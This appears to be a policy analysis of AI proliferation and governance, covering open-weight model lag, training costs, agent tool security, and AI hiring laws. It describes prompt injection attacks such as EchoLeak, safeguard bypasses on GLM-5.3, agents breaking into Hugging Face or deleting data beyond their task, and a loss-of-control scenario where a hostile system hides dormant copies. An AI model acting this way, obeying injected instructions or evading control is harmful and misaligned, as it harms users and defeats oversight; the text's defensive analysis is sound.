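*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of many tests and the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on November 4 and matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

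Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and counts back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because they need to come out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamples. If they needed a higher score outright, the average gap would be six months.

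Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks has to be measured separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

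| What the tests cover | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Open-weight models probably trail closed models in general ability by more than public tests show. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to those tests. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on tests with unpublished questions. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which these comparisons leave out.

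These figures all measure how old a closed model was when an open-weight model matched it, which may differ from the time it will take to match today's best. AISI warned that its results could not predict when an open-weight model would equal Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's independent figure also implies a delay of months.

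### What a $1 billion capability costs later

The cost of training shows when a small group could build a capability for itself. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it costs $1 billion ÷ *k*^*t*. It reaches $10 million, a hundredth of the original cost, when *k*^*t* = 100, so:

t = ln(100) / ln(k)

| Yearly fall in cost (*k*) | Years until $1 billion becomes $10 million |
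|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year better algorithms make a unit of computation 2.8 times as effective and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, which together give a *k* of about 3.9. The first number comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. With the same hardware trend, that range puts *k* between about 2.5 and 7.4. A value of 3 or 4 therefore has good support for training, although the data predate models that reason at length before answering, and AI systems that help with research could make costs fall faster.

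A *k* of 10 is closer to the yearly fall in the cost of running a model, for which Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 9, the slowest estimate they considered. Running costs matter more than training costs to a criminal who can download a finished model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

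The formula also assumes that each developer starts from scratch. A follower that copies outputs and published methods can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, got almost the same score and took about an eleventh of the computation to train. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, they would account for a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. Copying may explain some of the difference, but so may better training data or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

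Gundlach and colleagues expect cheap models to catch up with frontier models because extra computation brings diminishing returns. In the formula they use, a hundred times as much computation only halves a model's avoidable error in predicting text. The leader's advantage shrinks as all models' errors shrink. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for models that learn from their own attempts at problems instead of from a fixed body of human writing.

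A small group might wait three or four years for the cost of training a model with a given capability to fall from $1 billion to $10 million, but it won't need to if a large company publishes an equivalent model within months.

### Uranium and encryption

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosion, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Enrichment takes an industrial plant, where inspectors can measure the material and compare it with the records. Stolen knowledge doesn't remove the need for such a plant. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan still needed roughly a decade before it could build a bomb.

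Encryption had no such bottleneck. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export only software with short keys, often 40 bits long, which a computer could break by trying about a trillion combinations. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, and a 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The US government lifted most of the controls in 2000. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys, which let attackers read encrypted traffic.

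Governments can restrict the training of frontier models, as they restrict uranium, because it takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Once a model's parameters are public, they are hard to contain, like encryption. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model that size still takes several data-centre chips, but anyone can rent them. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains frontier models and how many copies they run, but are unlikely to stop a criminal from running one copy.

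A government could ban open-weight releases, but the strongest open-weight models come from China, beyond the reach of American or European law. In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, which Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, calls an effective ban. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon afterward. CAISI judged its cyber abilities significantly below those of the strongest closed American models, so it was not an equal substitute. The length of the delay also depends on what Chinese companies choose to publish. Without their models, the gap in December would have been Amazon Ergo's 177 days, almost twice as long as it was.

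### What defenders can do with a few months

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if limits delay the spread of capabilities by only months, resilience should be the urgent priority. To keep capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to control open-weight models and even access to closed ones. They also warn that a country relying on scarcity would be in serious trouble if a breakthrough suddenly made training cheap.

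Helen Toner of CSET also expects capabilities to spread, but sees the delay as an opportunity. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". This buffer exists even without a ban, because only a few rich companies can afford the capability until costs fall. A developer can make better use of it through staged access, giving trusted defenders a model before other people. Narayanan and Kapoor support such efforts but think they are far from enough, so the dispute is mainly about compulsory limits.

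Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives part of the credit to better ways of directing the models and filtering their results. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, had already found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than all sources had reported in any month of 2025.

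Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now "win, decisively". This is plausible for a browser with a skilled security team and automatic updates, but much less so for a hospital running old software. Staged access can also be very short. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed the public release of its parameters by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

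A repair protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs into working attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports similar results with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The model built attacks on six Firefox releases from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster therefore makes slow installation more dangerous.

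Suppose a software company takes 60 days to find and repair a flaw with a new closed model, and a hospital takes another 90 days to install the repair. If an open-weight model with the same abilities appears after seven months, the hospital is ready about two months early. If it appears after four months, the hospital is exposed for about 30 days. Cutting the installation time to 45 days would protect the hospital in both cases, and so would delaying the open-weight model by a month.

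Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Customers can still avoid screening if they find a supplier that doesn't do it. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers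 that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it.

Software patching has a longer record than most resilience measures. Bengio and colleagues (February 2026) found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against risks from AI. They cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Funding is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes this will fund. Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that countries that manage AI accidents well could overtake those that develop the technology first, which may give governments a selfish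 reason to spend more.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for relying on recovery is much weaker for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks, because a hospital can restore its records from a backup but can't bring back patients who died in a pandemic. A delay of a few months is therefore worth more if it prevents even one biological attack.

Recovery may also be impossible if people lose control of an AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would cause extreme harm from those where nobody could regain it. In the first kind, governments might have to shut down data centres, networks or even electricity supplies, and people who depend on them could die. A hostile system might also leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. An emergency plan is useless in the second kind, so Gruetzemacher recommends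 preparing earlier, for example by installing physical switches that can quickly shut down power plants. Backup supplies of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, which might make officials more willing to order one. Nobody has tested these proposals against an AI system that was trying to defeat them.

An adaptation buffer gives little protection against loss of control, because the danger can begin with the first developer's own model. Rules on training and internal use could apply at that point. But a competitor three months behind might soon face the same danger. Either the rules would have to cover that competitor too, or the first developer would have to find a solution and share it in time.

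## Rules for the tools and plugins that let AI act

A language model on its own can only produce text. To order a blood test or send an email, it needs other software to carry out its requests, and governments can write rules for that software too. Such rules could stay effective longer than limits on frontier models, because a hospital's record system can block a request no matter which model produced it.

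### How a model orders a blood test

An AI agent consists of at least one model and the software that gives it tools, according to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST is the US government's standards institute. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she needs a blood test, and the AI scribe is able to order one. The order takes four steps:

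1. The scribe's software sends the model the transcript and a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the details a request must contain, such as a patient number and the type of test.
2. The model replies with a request to use the ordering tool and fills in those details. Nothing has happened in the hospital yet.
3. The software checks the request and passes it to the record system with a credential, such as a password or a digital token, which establishes what the sender may do. The record system places the order.
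4. The record system returns an order number or an error message. The software adds this to the model's input, and the model either finishes the note or requests another tool.

An agent may go through this cycle hundreds of times in one task. The third step is the best place for a safeguard because it is the last point before a request changes anything. Ordinary software can check requests there. For example, it can reject any request about a patient whose chart isn't open, and it will apply that rule the same way every time, which a model may not.

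Companies used to write a separate connector for each pair of application and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and other large developers then adopted, replaces these connectors with a common format. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP gives models a consistent way to find and use outside tools, data and services. Connecting each of 10 applications to each of 200 services would take 2,000 separate connectors. With a common format, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 210.

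MCP uses OAuth, an older standard that lets a person authorise one program to use another without giving the first program their password. The program receives a token, which can be limited to certain actions and expire after a set time.

A common format also makes it easy to combine tools that nobody has tested together. A hospital could connect its scribe to an email tool that the integrator never considered.

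### An email that nobody had to open

A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read.

How much harm a hidden instruction can do depends on the AI's tools. A scribe that turns a recording into a draft note handles private data but has no way to send it out. If the hospital also lets the scribe read emails from patients, strangers can put text in front of the model. If it can send emails too, a hidden instruction could make it forward medical records to an attacker. The model is the same in all three cases. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes theft much harder, but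 an attacker might still get an agent to delete or falsify records it has permission to change.

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary text. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, follow the instructions and leak information through a link that the employee's browser loaded automatically. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

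Microsoft, the integrator, could do the most. It could separate outside emails from confidential files and stop Copilot's answers from loading outside content, and it was able to fix the product for everyone without customers having to do anything. The model's developer could have trained the model to resist such instructions better. Microsoft's customers could have limited which emails and files Copilot searched, though this would have made Copilot less useful, and the employee could do almost nothing.

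Microsoft already had a filter meant to catch malicious instructions, and the researchers got past it. Suppose a better filter blocked 99% of such emails. If its errors were independent, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would still have a good chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Filters and training are therefore useful, but a hospital with sensitive records also needs fixed limits on what its agents can do.

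### Capability added after training

Tools also make a model more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from the main training run or the standard training that follows it. They describe three sources:

- Inference gain comes from using more computation to answer a question. By repeatedly combining its own draft answers, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
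- Systems gain comes from tools, better instructions and software that coordinates several agents. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer's testers don't have, such as secret government data. Specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation, according to research the paper cites.

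Before release, a developer can test a model only with the tools and data it has and the techniques it knows about. Once somebody works out a better way to connect a model to tools, others can copy it cheaply. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers estimate what an attacker with a given budget could get from a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's maximum ability. They also suggest repeating the tests after release, when new techniques appear.

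Inference gain can also keep a model below a compute threshold. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts at each question.

Rules for particular sectors can miss these gains too. If a hospital added an ordering tool to its AI scribe and turned off approvals, the scribe could become a medical device under the MHRA's rules, even though neither the developer nor the integrator had changed anything. A general-purpose coding agent may have no sector regulator, even if someone gives it tools for finding security flaws.

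One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do with tools. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models would control most of the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach dangerous levels of capability by adding tools. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if some duties moved to companies that build on its models. But they also support rules for developers as organisations, and they don't want frontier safety duties for every product. They would reserve these duties for systems far more capable than their underlying models, and admit such systems are hard to identify among so many.

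### Permissions and identity

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that companies are ignoring this principle in their rush to use agents. Many give an agent an API key, a fixed code that works for anyone who obtains it and often gives access to everything a service offers. An agent with broad access may try unexpected methods to reach its goal and delete an entire dataset in the process.

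The scribe could instead have a token that covers one patient, lets it read allergies and draft orders, and expires when the consultation ends. A thief who copied the token would get very little. The hospital would choose these limits, but only the supplier of the record system can make them available. Telling the hospital to apply least privilege achieves nothing if the system offers only full access or none. A law could require suppliers of systems that hold sensitive data to offer narrow permissions.

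Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent with an open-ended task. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can set minimum permissions when it can't predict what the agent will need to do. Permissions that change during the task may help, but then some person or program has to decide on each change.

People also let agents log in with their passwords. If an AI scribe logs in as the doctor, the hospital's records will list the doctor as having ordered any tests the scribe orders. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system it acts for. Employers can arrange this for their own agents, but a shop or bank may be unable to distinguish a customer from an agent using the customer's password. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab have proposed a way for people to delegate limited authority to agents and keep a record of who authorised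 what.

Identity doesn't prevent prompt injection, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has genuine credentials. It does help investigators afterwards if the logs are detailed enough. A log that contains only the final order doesn't show whether the doctor's words or a stranger's email led to it. The integrator would need to record each tool request, the credential, the material the model had read and any approval. These logs would contain medical data, so the hospital would have to restrict access to them and decide when to delete them.

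### Approvals that people stop reading

Many proposals require a person to approve an agent's important actions. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them automatically. Attackers already exploit this with ordinary logins by sending repeated approval requests until the victim accepts one.

If an agent asked a doctor to approve 100 actions a day and each took 20 seconds to check, the doctor would spend 33 minutes on approvals. If it asked only about the five that nobody could undo, such as sending records outside the hospital, checking them would take less than two minutes. The integrator can reduce the approvals further by making more actions reversible. For example, the software could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes or keep deleted files for a month. The doctor could also approve a plan at the start, and the software could block any step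 outside it.

An approval rule would not have prevented EchoLeak. Copilot was answering a question, so the employee had no reason to expect an action that needed approval. Requests for information can also be dangerous. MCP lets a tool ask the user for more details during a task, and a malicious tool could ask for a password. The standard's warning against using this feature for sensitive information won't stop someone who intends to steal it.

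### Plugin marketplaces, incident reports and payments

A hospital can't easily examine the code of every plugin, so the operator of a plugin marketplace may be better placed to do it. A case from September 2025 shows that the operator would have to review updates as well as new plugins, and check who published them. Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a plugin for sending emails through MCP, was secretly copying users' messages to an outsider. Fifteen earlier versions had worked as advertised, and the copying began with an update. The plugin's author had no connection with Postmark, the email company in its name, and had distributed it through npm, a public software library where anyone can publish.

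Reviewing a plugin only when it is first published would not catch malicious code added in a later update. A useful rule would require a marketplace to verify publishers' identities, examine updates and warn everyone who had installed a plugin that turned out to be malicious. But reviewing updates takes time and money and can delay urgent security repairs. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. A marketplace could reduce this burden by reviewing a plugin that reports the weather less strictly than one that can send messages, move money or read private data.

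Incident reports would let one company's experience protect others, but their usefulness would depend heavily on how the rule defines an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the US government's new name for AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. A compulsory reporting scheme that copied this definition could therefore leave out attacks like EchoLeak unless another rule covered them. Hamin's draft for NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), proposes common terms for attacks on AI systems, which would make reports from different companies easier to compare.

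Banks and payment companies can limit losses without knowing anything about the model. If a customer gives an agent a separate card with a limit of $200 a day, a hidden instruction can't make it spend more than that. A bank could also delay large transfers or ask the customer to confirm any payment to a new recipient. These limits fail if the agent uses the customer's ordinary card and password, so they depend on agents having their own identities.

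### What governments have issued

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but many agents fall outside its high-risk categories.

| Document | Addressed to | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Least privilege, restricted network access, a way to stop agents quickly, notice to the government | No |
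| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits on tools and data, human approval at important points, lists of permitted services | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Human oversight, monitoring, logs | Yes, but not before December 2027 |

The American key practices advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses, which is realistic after the breaches of 2026, but companies can legally ignore this advice. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also relies on voluntary guidelines, along with industry-developed standards and research on agents' identity. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* notes that such documents often influence what supervisors expect and buyers require, so a supplier may have to follow them to win a contract.

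Singapore's framework deals most directly with tools. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says that it covers both agents a company builds and those it buys. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that it recommends limiting agents' ability to write to databases, running their code in isolation and using contracts to divide responsibility among companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies and advice on third-party agents and on people's tendency to trust automation too much. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court might treat the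 framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act lets deployers decide how to organise the human oversight that the provider specifies, Wang explains. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Even once those duties apply, an agent that books business trips would probably not count as high-risk. European data protection law already applies whenever an agent handles personal data. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have published views on agents.

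### Agents outside any marketplace

A criminal can download an open-weight model, write the tools and run the agent without using a marketplace or a developer's service. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while it is running. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the basic technology commercially, but this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium ability. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. Ansari made the ratings alone, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

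Further training can remove the safeguards inside an open-weight model, but controls outside the model can remain. A criminal's agent still needs a login to read a hospital's records, a bank account to receive stolen money and perhaps a cloud company to supply computing power. The best argument for placing some duties on the services that agents connect to is that a bank or a record system can apply the same limits to every agent. An agent can avoid those limits by breaking in through a security flaw, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so restricting permissions does not replace fixing the software.

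### The privacy cost of watching the cloud

Cloud companies could monitor the agents running on their computers for misuse. Goemans and colleagues consider three methods: checking customers' identities, scanning the content of requests, and looking for unusual patterns of computation. Scanning is the most intrusive. It can reveal a patient's illness or a lawyer's case, whereas monitoring a training run reveals something about one company's project.

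Scanning would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a cloud company handles a billion requests a day and 100 of them are serious misuse. A scanner that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests would flag:

100 × 0.99 = 99 harmful requests

about 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 harmless requests

Only about one flagged request in 10,000 would be harmful. Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising when combined. Suppose staff read a flagged request only if the customer is also using an unusual amount of computation, which is true of half the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then read about 10,000 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, so about one in 200 would be harmful. Customers would have more privacy because staff would read 99% fewer harmless requests, but the company would miss half the misuse that the scanner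 had found.

An attacker could avoid the second test by spreading the work over many accounts, and heavy computation may become so common that it no longer stands out. Customers who rent hardware and run their own models are even harder to monitor, because the cloud company may not see their requests. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially possible, even with techniques that analyse data without exposing it. A duty to verify only customers who rent large amounts of computing power would be much less intrusive, but would do little to stop a criminal who needs to run only one agent.

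## What laws on the use of AI have achieved

Several laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, are binding, unlike most guidance on agents. Only New York City's has a record of more than three years. Most of the others took effect recently or have yet to take effect. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older laws that regulators now apply to AI.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Position in early December 2026 |
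|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Software that weighs heavily in hiring or promotion | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice to applicants | City consumer and worker protection department | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending | Risk management, impact assessments | State attorney general | Repealed before its duties began |
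| Colorado's SB 189 | AI in important decisions | Disclosure, human review | State attorney general | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses, and AI in some regulated products | Testing, documentation, human oversight, logs | Mainly national authorities | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU nudification ban | Sexual images of a real person without consent, or child abuse material | Not to supply or use AI for this | National authorities and the European Commission | In force since December 2 |
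| US medical device law | Software meant for diagnosis or treatment | Evidence before sale, reports of faults | Food and Drug Administration | In force |
| US credit law | A refusal of credit | Specific reasons for the refusal | Federal and state agencies, courts | In force |

### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses covered software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

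impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

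*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, describes the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Even among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

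Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a software score 34% of the weight and an interview and a written test 33% each. If the employer moves two percentage points from the score to the interview, the law no longer applies, though hardly any hiring decisions would change.

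Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't see the weights. Consumer Reports wrote to the employers in the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

An employer with a poor result also has a reason to hide it. The penalty for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win more than that in a discrimination case. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that threshold.

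Gerchick and colleagues later analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications. Some of that software may not rank or reject anyone, so the 2% isn't a compliance rate.

The published audits can also miss discrimination when applicants don't give their sex or race. Suppose software selects 200 of 400 men and 170 of 400 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.85. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If half were men, of whom 80 advanced, and half were women, of whom 20 advanced, the true ratio is much lower:

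(190 ÷ 500) ÷ (280 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.68

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law, and called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department.

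The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints. Those changes could improve enforcement a lot, but they wouldn't stop employers from deciding that the law doesn't cover them.

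The law also places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their software from vendors, who hold much of the data an auditor needs. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak duty on the downstream company alone can backfire.

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the people who took over the screening were, and no law requires employers to publish audits of human screeners.

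### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

Colorado tried a broader approach. Its 2024 Act placed duties on both developers and deployers of AI used in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Both would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system.

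These duties were due to begin in February 2026. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the start to the end of June 2026. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the Act before companies had to comply with it. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the replacement concentrates on deployers, who must disclose their use of AI and let people ask for a human to review a consequential decision.

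Human review can help an applicant whose file contains an obvious mistake, but it is a poor way to detect bias. If software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, someone who reads one rejected woman's application can't see the difference, which appears only across many applications. An impact assessment could have revealed it before the employer used the software. The 2024 Act never took effect, so there is no evidence of how often assessments would have revealed bias, or whether they would have cost as much as businesses feared.

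### Europe's postponed high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. It lists high-risk uses in biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections. It also counts AI in products such as machinery and medical devices as high-risk if the AI has a safety function and the product already needs an outside safety assessment.

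Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, which is often an integrator. It must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, document the system, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the system and keep logs. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's rights before they first use a system.

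None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 amendment delayed the duties for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also delayed those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the reasons. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and member states were slow to set up their supervisory systems and arrangements for assessing products. These delays made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. The European Commission had proposed to link the start to the readiness of the standards, but the European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

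Medical devices already had expert regulators, but many governments had to find or create a supervisor for hiring software and automated exam marking. Standards bodies also had to define "accurate" and "overseen" for very different products. Meanwhile, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which a single office supervises, began in August 2025.

### The ban on nudification apps

The same amendment banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

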